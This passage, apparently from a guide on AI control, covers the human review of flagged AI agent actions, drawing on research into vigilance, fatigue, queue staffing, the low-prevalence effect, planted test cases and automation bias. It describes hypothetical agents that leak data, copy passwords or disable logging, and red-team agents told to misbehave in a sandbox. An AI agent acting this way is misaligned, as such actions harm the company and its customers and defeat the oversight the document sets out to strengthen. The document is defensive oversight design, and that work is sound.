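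Little evidence supports the 20-minute figure. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that it did not come from research on baggage screening, and that people in the field believe it came from laboratory studies of vigilance. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners do a simulated task for 60 minutes and found no drop in performance, whether or not the screeners took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes. However, screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

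The 2023 study tested longer sessions at a real airport over four months. Twenty-two screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, and another 19 worked for about 20 minutes. The airport's software occasionally inserted a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, so the researchers could measure how many each group caught. The two groups caught almost the same share, 85.5% and 85.7%. Screeners in the long-session group worked faster as the session went on, and their detection fell over time only when they were going through many images per minute.

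The study is weaker evidence for hour-long sessions than it might appear, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired and the average session lasted only 35 minutes. Those who answered a survey afterwards said, on average, that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that the ideal session would last about 32. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results.

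Even 30 minutes can be too long when the workload is heavy. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier airport study in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of the inserted weapons at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share they missed more than doubled.

*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, covering 642,035 test images seen by 1,482 screeners over two years. Detection fell slightly even within sessions of about 20 minutes, and fell faster when the workload was high. The same screeners missed 13.1% of the weapons at the checkpoint. In a quiet room, the miss rate was 1.1 percentage points lower, a reduction of about one miss in twelve.

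Both airport studies found that differences between screeners mattered much more than the length of the session. In Buser and colleagues' analysis, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. An organisation's break schedule is therefore probably a smaller problem than the differences between its reviewers.

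### How far reading logs resembles screening baggage

The screeners in the long-session group took under four seconds per image and looked at about 250 images in an average session. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case reads about six cases in the same time, so the 20-minute limit is difficult to transfer directly to case review. Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020) say in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* that it is still an open question whether findings from dull laboratory tasks apply to office workers with complicated, stressful jobs.

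Reading logs has some advantages over watching Mackworth's pointer. A reviewer who drifts off halfway through a log can go back and reread it, but a Mackworth observer could not go back to a missed double step. Reviewers can also set their own pace, which Hemmerich and colleagues say can improve vigilance. A case also has a story to follow. The reviewer of the payments command, for example, had to work out what the report needed and whether that included payment data.

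But reading also gives people more ways to save effort. A screener has one picture to search, and Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, note that an almost empty tray needs hardly any searching. A reviewer can open the report's code or just trust the agent's note, and her verdict won't show which she did. Shortcuts like this would be the equivalent of the screeners' faster searches under load, and they are consistent with the decline over repeated prompts in the Claude Code trial. I therefore expect the number of similar, harmless cases in a row to matter more for reviewers than the minutes themselves.

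A sensible starting point is 40 minutes of reading, or six to seven cases, followed by a 10-minute break, with reviewers free to stop sooner. The exact pattern may not matter much. Buser and colleagues describe an experiment in which novices did equally well with 10-minute breaks, 5-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked. Sleep probably matters more, since lack of it worsens the vigilance decrement, especially in demanding tasks. If agents run all night, reviewers in another time zone can read the held cases, or the company can leave those agents waiting until morning.

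### The dispute over decision fatigue

The vigilance decrement is about failing to notice things. Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people, so they make worse ones as they go on. The best-known evidence for it is a 2011 study of Israeli parole judges, who were much more likely to release prisoners in the morning or just after a food break. The researchers suggested that judges worn out by hard cases fell back on the easy, safe choice of keeping the prisoner in jail.

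Critics mainly argued that the study overestimated the effect. The order of cases is one possible source of error. If prisoners with weak cases tend to appear at the end of a session, approvals will fall towards each break even if the judges aren't tired. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) report in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that a later study found a similar but weaker pattern, and that other research on judges has had mixed results.

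Andersson and colleagues object more broadly that almost any change over a working day can be explained as decision fatigue. Researchers have used it to explain both why doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in the day and why they recommend surgery less often. AI control would have the same problem, since a tired reviewer might approve a case because that takes the least work or escalate it because that is safest, and either could count as evidence for the theory.

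To avoid this, Andersson and colleagues committed to specific predictions before running their main analysis. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who judge how urgently each caller needs care. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would choose their own most common rating more often. One test compared nurses near the end of a shift with nurses who had just started, during the period when morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Calls go to whichever nurse is free, so both groups get the same mix of patients. Another test compared calls before and after breaks.

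The data supported neither prediction. In every main test, they were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as they were under the predicted effect. This is strong evidence against a large, general effect on the choices people make, but fatigue could still do harm in other ways. The tests only measured shifts in the ratings, and nurses could make more mistakes in both directions without causing a shift. Each nurse was also talking to a patient, which may hold attention better than reading a log does.

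Some evidence from desk work supports the other side. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. Forecasts became less accurate as analysts issued more of them in a day. Forecasting resembles reviewing in that each judgement turns out right or wrong, but the busiest days may also have been the hardest to forecast.

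A company doesn't have enough reason to distrust every late-afternoon verdict, but it can test whether its own reviewers get worse during a shift. It can copy the Swedish design by overlapping two shifts, randomly assigning both groups cases from the same queue, and comparing their verdicts.

### Disturbing material and strain

Most cases at the software company are commands, code and reports, which may be tedious but are rarely upsetting. But if agents handle messages or images from the public, reviewers may have to read about suicide or look at violence and sexual abuse. Content moderators review such material to decide what social media platforms should remove. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement doesn't show how common such harm is, but it is a good enough reason for employers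 to plan for it.

The company could put disturbing cases in a separate queue, staff it with volunteers, and limit how much of it anyone reviews in a day. Images could start out blurred, with a written description beside them, so that reviewers look closely only when they need to. Reviewers should be able to leave this queue without giving a reason or harming their careers.

Catch rates are a poor way to monitor strain. In the simulated screening task, breaks reduced distress without changing performance, so a manager who looked only at performance would have seen no benefit from them. Employers need to ask reviewers how they are doing, preferably through someone other than their manager.

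### How many reviewers to hire

Suppose first that the company has people read all 600 flagged cases. At six minutes each, this takes 60 hours a day. If each reviewer reads for four hours, the company needs 15 reviewers a day, and each reads 40 cases.

Four hours of reading, split into six 40-minute sessions with 10-minute breaks between them, takes up 4 hours and 50 minutes of an eight-hour day. Reviewers also have to write up escalations, call employees to ask what they meant, train, and hand over unfinished cases. If the company assumed six hours of reading, ten reviewers would seem to be enough, but any of this other work would cut into their reading time or breaks.

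If agents run every day of the year and each employee works 220 days, the company needs 15 × 365 / 220, or about 25 employees, to have 15 reviewers each day. Sorting the cases first reduces this to about 12 employees. The 180 cases left after sorting take about 25 hours to review if reviewers spend 20 minutes on each held case, which requires seven reviewers a day.

### Why reviewers need idle time

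The sum above is flawed because it matches 60 hours of work with exactly 60 hours of reading. Cases don't arrive evenly, so reviewers will sometimes have nothing to read and at other times have several cases waiting. They can't recover the time lost in quiet spells, so without spare capacity the backlog keeps growing.

Queueing theory gives a simple estimate of how much spare capacity is enough. For one reviewer who reads cases in order of arrival, the average wait before reading starts is:

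W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average reading time, and ρ ("rho") is the load, the share of the reviewer's available time spent reading. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that reading times vary so widely that even a half-read case takes another s minutes on average.

The formula follows from two facts. If a new case has L cases ahead of it on average, including the one on the reviewer's screen, its average wait is W = L × s. L also equals the arrival rate times the average time a case spends waiting and being read, which is W + s. Since the arrival rate times s is the load, ρ, substituting for L gives W = ρ × (W + s), and solving for W gives the formula.

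With six minutes per case, a reviewer can read at most ten cases an hour:

| Load | Cases arriving per hour | Average wait | Cases that wait over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 minutes | under 1% |
| 80% | 8 | 24 minutes | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 54 minutes | 33% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 114 minutes | 58% |

Raising the load from 80% to 95% adds only 1.5 cases an hour but increases the average wait from 24 minutes to 114. An agent whose action needs approval sits idle for the whole wait.

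Real queues differ from this one in ways that partly cancel out. If every case took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long. Sharing a queue shortens them even more. With five reviewers, the average wait is about 3 minutes at 80% load and 21 minutes at 95%. But flagged cases often come in bursts, which the formula doesn't account for. One faulty agent that triggers 40 flags at once creates four hours of reading for one person.

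To run at 80% load, the company needs 75 hours of available time for its 60 hours of reading. It could schedule 19 reviewers a day instead of 15, or keep the 15 available for five hours each and have them read for about four. The extra time also helps cover absences. If three of 15 reviewers fall ill when the load is 80%, the other 12 can still finish the reading, but at 100% load.

When no agent is waiting for approval, reviewers can use the spare time to read cases from the later batch, which can wait a few hours. A held case then waits only for the case someone is already reading and any other held cases ahead of it. The batch still needs enough reading time of its own, or reviewers will miss the deadline for undoing those actions.

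### Speed targets and care

A manager with a long queue will be tempted to ask reviewers to read faster, even though this can lower the catch rate. By the formula, cutting the average reading time from six minutes to five at 95% load reduces the wait from 114 minutes to 19. Everyone notices the shorter queue, but if the catch rate drops from 70% to 60% as a result, the company also misses one more harmful action every three or four days, probably without anyone noticing.

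Screeners seem to trade accuracy for speed without being told to. Latscha and colleagues cite field research in which screeners sped up when passenger queues were long. As evidence that performance suffers under time pressure, they also cite *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), an experiment that gave people either five or ten seconds per image. In Buser and colleagues' study, the screeners who sped up under a heavy load also caught fewer weapons.

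A minimum reading time would not solve the problem, because slow reading isn't always careful. In the quiet room, Latscha and colleagues' screeners took longer on the images where they missed the weapon than on those where they found it. A reviewer can also leave a case open for six minutes while thinking about something else.

Managers should be responsible for meeting a target set for the whole queue. For example, the company could aim to have 90% of held cases read within an hour, and add reviewers or improve the sorting when it misses that target. Individual reviewers should have no daily quota and no counter of waiting cases. Reading times are still worth recording, because a reviewer who takes seven minutes per case in the morning and three in the afternoon may need a break or a different task.

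The company also needs a rule for days when there are more cases than reviewers can read. Held actions should stay on hold, even if agents sit idle and the sales report is late. If held actions go ahead after an hour without an answer, human review will be weakest on the busiest days.

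## Testing reviewers and keeping rare cases visible

Even reviewers with light caseloads and regular breaks can miss harmful cases, because they rarely see one. At the software company, a reviewer who reads 40 of the 600 flagged cases a day sees a harmful one about every five days. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. An organisation can counter this effect and measure its reviewers' catch rate by putting known harmful examples into the queue.

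### Why people miss what they seldom meet

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota's *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. Wolfe adds in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) that when targets are very common, people miss fewer of them and raise more false alarms.

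Wolfe's explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a target. Eye-tracking studies support the first part. Donnelly and colleagues report that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. A reviewer who stops sooner might not open the sales report's code. One who wants stronger evidence might open it, see that it never uses payment data, and decide the agent probably had some reason for its request.

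When a reviewer demands stronger evidence before calling a case harmful, her criterion, c, rises. Suppose c rises from 0.56 to 1.0 while d′, her ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones, stays at 2.17. Her cut-off is d′/2 + c above the average for harmless cases, so it moves from 1.645 to 2.085 standard deviations. The share of harmless cases she wrongly flags falls from 5% to 1.9%. Her catch rate also falls, from 70% to 53%, because the average harmful case, at 2.17, is now barely above the cut-off.

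If the whole team changes in this way, it catches 1.6 harmful actions a day instead of 2.1, and its false alarms fall from 30 a day to 11. The approver would probably be pleased, because escalations drop from 32 a day to about 13 and a larger share of them involve harmful actions.

It is often sensible to require more evidence for rare events, because an apparent sighting of something rare is more likely to be a mistake. But at the software company, a criterion of 1.0 is only right if a miss is about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, and missing a leaked payments table is probably much worse than that.

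### Missed cancers and missed weapons

Experts are also prone to the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% to about 1% of mammograms. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic.

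The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their verdicts in the laboratory, but Evans and colleagues point out that this should have made them less careful there. The reported error rates imply that the criterion, c, was higher in the clinic (0.16 against −0.28), but also that sensitivity, d′, was lower (1.37 against 1.79), so a change in criterion may not explain the whole difference in error rates. With so few cases, however, the difference in d′ could be due to chance.

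Wolfe also tested newly trained airport screeners, who did better when there were more banned objects to find. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, a large analysis of the smartphone game Airport Scanner, suggests that the rarity of each type of object matters as well as the overall rate. Players searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They missed the rare items this often even though half of all the bags contained something illegal (Medical Xpress, 2013). A reviewer who often sees agents delete files they shouldn't could still miss the rare agent that copies a password.

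### How feedback changes the criterion

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched when targets were present about half the time and when they were present no more than 30% of the time. The criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, a very large difference. The comparisons showed no reliable change in d′, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

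The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think this is because almost all feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the expectation that the next image will be empty too. Without feedback, people have to guess how common targets are. In some related tasks, their judgments shift in the opposite direction, and they start to call borderline cases targets.

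These results have limitations. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons. Few of the studies tested prevalence below 1%, which is the range of the software company's queue.

Reviewers in AI control usually hear more about their false alarms than about the harmful cases they miss. The approver responds to their escalations, and about 30 of the 32 each day are false alarms. They learn of a harmful case they let through only if someone happens to discover the damage. Caruso and colleagues did not study this kind of feedback, but it seems likely to raise reviewers' criterion for escalating, because nearly every correction they receive is for being too suspicious.

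### Remedies and their cost in false alarms

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Researchers have made people wait before answering, split each image in half, and shown people which parts they had not yet looked at, but none of these reliably helped.

One of the few early successes in reducing missed rare targets came from briefly making targets frequent. Wolfe and colleagues showed people a long run of images, few of which had targets, and interrupted it with a short block in which half did. They told people after each answer in that block whether they were right, and people then missed fewer of the rare targets. The study of newly trained airport screeners used a similar design, with many banned objects in the fourth of five sets. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners' better detection carried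 over into the last set, when banned objects were rare again.

Bursts take reviewers away from the real queue, so *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested scattering the extra targets among the ordinary images. Students searched for a letter T among Ls. The researchers added probe images that always contained a T, and pointed it out after the student answered. The scattered probes worked about as well as a burst. In a later experiment that also used the letter O as a target, students found 74.4% of the rare targets with probes and 68.7% without.

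When every probe contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in probes. Probes helped even when nobody pointed out the target, but when a letter appeared in only a fifth of the probes, students needed feedback to get better at finding it.

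Researchers disagree about whether these methods make people more perceptive or just more willing to answer "yes". *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes the effect of Wolfe's bursts as a change in criterion, because false alarms rose along with detections. Becker and colleagues found no rise in false alarms with bursts or probes, but false alarms in their letter task were so rare (around 1–2%) that they could not calculate d′. Reading logs leaves much more room for doubt than looking for a T, so an organisation should expect at least some extra false alarms.

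Kunar and colleagues tried to change people's motivation instead. They had untrained volunteers look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, some volunteers got made-up feedback that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. When the made-up criticism covered both misses and false alarms, false alarms still rose and misses did not clearly fall. Signing a pledge to search carefully helped in a letter task but not with mammograms.

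In the most promising and most honest version, volunteers read a passage about why finding cancers matters and then missed fewer of them, with no detectable increase in false alarms. But they also became more willing to report a cancer (their criterion fell), and with only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small increase in false alarms. Employers should avoid false feedback in any case, because reviewers who discover it will have little reason to believe their real scores. They can instead tell reviewers truthfully what a leaked payments table would do to customers. Rewards can help too, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

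Airports already use something like probes. The test images in the baggage studies came from software called threat image projection, which tells screeners straight away when they have spotted a test. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and check their individual performance. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was better at airports with the system than at those without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. Much of the performance data is secret, so it is hard to know how large the benefit is or which settings work best.

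Any remedy that works by lowering the criterion makes more work for the approver. If the software company's reviewers lowered their criterion from 1.0 back to 0.56, they would catch one more harmful action every two days and raise about 19 more false alarms a day, or about 38 for each extra harmful action caught. If the approver spends ten minutes on each, the extra false alarms take more than three hours a day. The company should plan for that time before it asks reviewers to be more suspicious, or the approver will soon ask them to flag fewer actions.

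### Writing planted test cases

For AI control, the most useful of these methods is to plant test cases throughout the review queue. Reviewers then see harmful cases more often, and the organisation can measure how many they catch because it knows the right answers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each image, so measuring reviewers' performance may be a stronger reason to use them than improving it.

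A small test team should write the plants. Its members shouldn't review cases, since they would recognise their own work, and they shouldn't report to the manager of the review team, who would benefit from easy plants. They can draw on three sources:

- harmful actions that agents took in the past, with names and details changed
- harmful actions that a reviewer passed and someone discovered later
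- actions by an agent that the team has told to misbehave inside an isolated copy of the company's systems

Past misses are especially valuable because they are hard in the same way as real cases. Evans and colleagues used some mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal, but in which the cancer was visible in hindsight. Someone other than the person who wrote a plant should confirm that it really is harmful. Otherwise a reviewer who correctly passes a harmless plant will be recorded as having missed a harmful one.

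The team also needs a list of the types of harm it cares about, such as leaking data, gaining access, deleting records and turning off logging. Every type should appear regularly in the probes, because probes did not help people find targets that never appeared in them.

### Keeping plants indistinguishable

Reviewers who can tell that a case was planted will catch it without doing the work a real case requires. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners described projected images with visible editing flaws, and others with the weapon placed where no terrorist would put it because it would be too easy to find. The equivalent in a planted log might be an agent account nobody has heard of, or a harmful command with no plausible task around it.

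To avoid this, Evans and colleagues gave each patient a fictitious name, identification number and date of birth, but kept the true year of birth so that the images matched the age. They also supplied a suitable medical history. Each case appeared only once, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one.

To test people who review agents' actions, the test team should build each planted case around a complete session from an ordinary task, with realistic timestamps and the usual number of routine steps. The team should then run the case through the monitor like any other action and use it only if the monitor flags it. Reviewers never see the harmful actions that the monitor misses, so testing them on those wouldn't measure how well they do their job. Planted cases should arrive at irregular times, and the team should retire each one after use because reviewers discuss cases with each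 other.

A careful reviewer may phone the employee who set the task, and if that employee has never heard of it, the reviewer will know that something is wrong with the record. To prevent this, the team can arrange for a few employees to be named as the task-setters in plants and to answer questions as though the tasks were real.

The test team can check whether its planted cases pass as real ones by planting harmless cases too. If it builds three a day with the same methods, it will have about 90 after a month. Reviewers who escalate 5% of ordinary harmless cases should escalate four or five of these. If they escalate 18, they are probably reacting to the way the test team writes.

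### When to tell reviewers, and how to avoid live harm

Reviewers should know from the start that the queue contains planted cases, what the organisation will use the results for, and who will see them. All of Evans and colleagues' radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and this did not help them spot the inserted cases. Testing would also be hard to keep secret for long, and reviewers who found out might reasonably feel that their employer had tried to trap them.

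After a reviewer submits a verdict on a harmful plant, the software should reveal that the case was a test and point out the evidence. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially on misses, because a target that someone has overlooked doesn't make targets seem more common. Feedback after every decision has been found to raise the criterion, but it consists mostly of reminders that nothing was there, which feedback on harmful plants alone avoids. Results for the harmless plants can wait for a monthly summary.

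The timing also matters because most of the harmful cases will now be tests. A reviewer who finds something alarming may think it is "probably just a plant" and handle it less carefully. She should have no way to mark a case as a suspected test. She escalates the case, and everyone treats it as real unless the software immediately tells her it was a plant.

A plant should be only a record with no live command behind it, so that nothing happens if a reviewer approves it. The Claude Code trial worked this way, changing only the text on the screen. Plants should contain no real customer data or passwords, even expired ones. Evans and colleagues had to prevent their invented patients from receiving official reports, and the software company needs a similar block so that a caught plant doesn't lead someone to suspend a working agent or withdraw its credentials. The software can intercept plants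 when reviewers escalate them, which also spares the approver about 19 extra cases a day. The people who handle emergencies should have access to a list of all current plants, but reviewers and agents should not.

### How many plants to use

Suppose the company adds 27 planted harmful cases a day to its 600 flagged cases. Harmful cases then rise from 3 in 600 (0.5%) to 30 in 627 (4.8%), and each of the 15 reviewers sees about two a day instead of one every five days. At six minutes each, the planted cases take 2.7 hours a day to read. If the reviewers have a combined 75 hours a day, this raises their load from 80% to about 84%.

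It is unclear how much raising prevalence from 0.5% to 4.8% would improve detection. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the criterion shift shrank steadily with each percentage point of prevalence, so an increase of 4.3 points would undo only about an eighth of the average shift. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* instead reports a logarithmic relationship, in which each doubling of prevalence matters about equally. On a logarithmic scale, the increase would cover about half the distance from 0.5% to 50%. The logarithmic relationship may be the better guide because it comes from much rarer targets, but it also comes from a game. In Becker and colleagues' study, probes made up between a sixth and a quarter of all images, far more than the company would use.

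Planting also helps less when there are more types of harm to cover. If the company spreads 27 plants a day over nine types, each type gets three, and no single type becomes common. It may be better to use more plants for the most damaging types.

Measuring the catch rate is more predictable. The number of plants needed to estimate a catch rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

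For a catch rate of 70% and a margin of five percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05², or about 323. The team as a whole gets through that many in 12 days. An individual reviewer sees only 1.8 plants a day, so the same precision takes about 180 working days:

| Catch rate to estimate | Margin | Plants needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team | 5 points | 323 | 12 |
| One reviewer | 5 points | 323 | 180 |
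| One reviewer | 10 points | 81 | 45 |
| One reviewer | 15 points | 36 | 20 |

A monthly ranking of reviewers would therefore mostly reflect chance. After 20 days, two equally good reviewers could easily score 60% and 80%. The company can still use individual results to notice a reviewer who is struggling badly, and the team's results to judge the effect of a new tool or a change in caseload.

A separate test session with many harmful cases would give faster results for individual reviewers. Peltier and Becker had 141 students search for a letter that was present either half the time or 10% of the time, and students' scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.67. A short test like this can help identify stronger and weaker reviewers, but it will probably overestimate how many harmful cases they catch in the real queue. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 12% of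 cancers in such a session and 30% at work.

The false alarm rate needs no special test, because nearly every ordinary case is harmless and the approver finds out which escalations were unnecessary. Both rates together help explain a bad month. If the catch rate falls to 53% while false alarms fall to 1.9%, reviewers have raised their criterion for escalating, and more planted cases or a reminder of the harm a miss can cause may help. If the catch rate falls to 53% but false alarms stay at 5%, d′ has fallen to about 1.7, which means the reviewers have become worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, perhaps because the agents have started doing work that the reviewers don't understand.

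### Why approval rates and reading times are poor substitutes

Approval rates and reading times are convenient to use because the software already records them, but they don't show how well a reviewer catches harmful cases. For example, a reviewer who catches 70% of harmful cases and wrongly escalates 5% of harmless ones approves 94.7% of all cases. A reviewer who escalates 5.3% of cases at random has the same approval rate but catches only about 5% of the harmful ones.

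Reading time is more informative, at least in simple tasks. In Peltier and Becker's study, students who took longer before deciding that a letter was absent were much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. But these students had no reason to fake their times, and the airport screeners showed that slow reading isn't always careful. If a reviewer works unusually fast one afternoon, that is a reason to check how they did on recent planted cases, but the speed proves little by itself.

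### When plants differ from real cases

The catch rate on planted cases applies to real cases only to the extent that the two are alike. Suppose reviewers recognise nine of the 27 daily planted cases by some flaw in how the team made them, and catch 70% of the other 18. They will score 80%, and the company will believe its reviewers miss 20% of harmful actions when they miss 30%.

The test team can only plant the kinds of harm it has thought of, so real cases can be harder to catch than planted ones. This is a bigger problem than flawed plants, and more testing doesn't correct for it. Adding more easy plants only makes the estimate of how well reviewers catch easy plants more precise.

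Plants may even draw reviewers' attention away from the kinds of problems they leave out. In Becker and colleagues' study, students looked first at shapes like the ones in the probes. They did not become significantly worse at finding the letter that never appeared in the probes, but a reviewer with limited time might become worse at finding problems that the plants leave out. For example, someone who has caught 40 plants about leaked data may read every case looking for leaked data.

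The company can reduce these problems by changing who writes the plants every few months, bringing in outsiders who haven't seen the existing plants, and reporting catch rates separately for easy and hard cases, with most attention to the hard ones. Whenever someone discovers that a reviewer approved a real harmful action, the test team should check whether any recent plant resembled it. If none did, the team has found a type of harm missing from its list, and the existing catch rate doesn't measure how often reviewers would notice it.

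## Choosing what reviewers see, and in what order

Reviewers can also miss harmful cases because of what they are shown and in what order. A reviewer's verdict can depend on whether she reads an agent's full record or a summary, whether she sees the monitor's score, and what she sees first. This can happen even when nobody is trying to mislead her, because people read evidence differently once they have seen a conclusion about it.

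### Automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. At the software company, a reviewer shows this bias if she approves a file deletion because the monitor gave it a low score, even though the list of deleted files in front of her includes some the company needs.

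Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate toward the first number or judgement a person sees. A reviewer who would have rated the deletion's risk at 70 out of 100 might rate it at 50 after seeing a score of 30.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that fits an existing belief and to discount information that doesn't. If the reviewer expects the deleted files to be junk, she may open the ones with "temp" in their names and stop there. Her search then seems to support the monitor's score, although the score led her to search that way.

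A reviewer who always follows the monitor adds nothing to it, though following it is often sensible because it may be right more often than she is. The company pays her to catch the monitor's mistakes, and the biases make her more likely to miss them.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on this, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram had a rating beside it that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

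Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so they exaggerate how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' performance with and without AI advice. Ten breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% to 39%. Any effect of having seen the images before should have helped them. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen the images to include many of the tool's errors.

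AI training doesn't seem to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician. Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review, describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system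 was unreliable.

Professionals do better in some settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a trial in which general cardiologists who worked with an AI model usually identified the details it had made up, and made fewer errors overall. One invented detail was a heart abnormality that the patient's scan report didn't mention. A cardiologist can check an invented finding against the report, but when an AI misses a tumour, the reader has no claim to check. Reviewers of agents will encounter both invented details and omissions.

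### Checking without finding the error

One possible remedy is to give reviewers more time to check. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated which answer was right, saw GPT-4's answer, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

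GPT-4's answers were correct 75% of the time. Participants answered 74% correctly without the research questions and 73% with them, which is not a significant difference. They had each spent about 16 hours on research but would have scored just as well by copying all of GPT-4's answers.

Participants' confidence in the AI's answer rose after they read it and again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But many participants treated a lack of contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

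Finding nothing wrong with an answer is strong evidence that it is right only if the search would probably have found a problem. Suppose that 25 out of 100 answers are wrong, and that 20 minutes of research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. The research exposes 5 wrong answers. Of the 95 answers that remain, 75 are right, so finding nothing should raise a person's confidence only from 75% to 79%. If the research exposed four wrong answers in five, finding nothing should raise it to 94%.

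Someone who reasoned like this would become less confident in the wrong answers on average. They would have 79% confidence in the 20 they failed to expose and none in the other 5, for an average of 63%. The participants' average went up instead, so they probably gave too much weight to finding nothing.

For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of the AI-written research questions would be likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may also have worked through the research questions mechanically. The study tested laypeople on specialist subjects with an old model, and a reviewer who knows the company's systems should be able to check more than they could.

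Even people with relevant skills often run checks that couldn't reveal the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people who knew Python complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants had to run basic tests, which they knew didn't cover every requirement. In 71 attempts, the agent's code contained a defect that the tests did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). In 34 of the other 43 attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

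Most of them had done some checking of their own:

| How far the participant got | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
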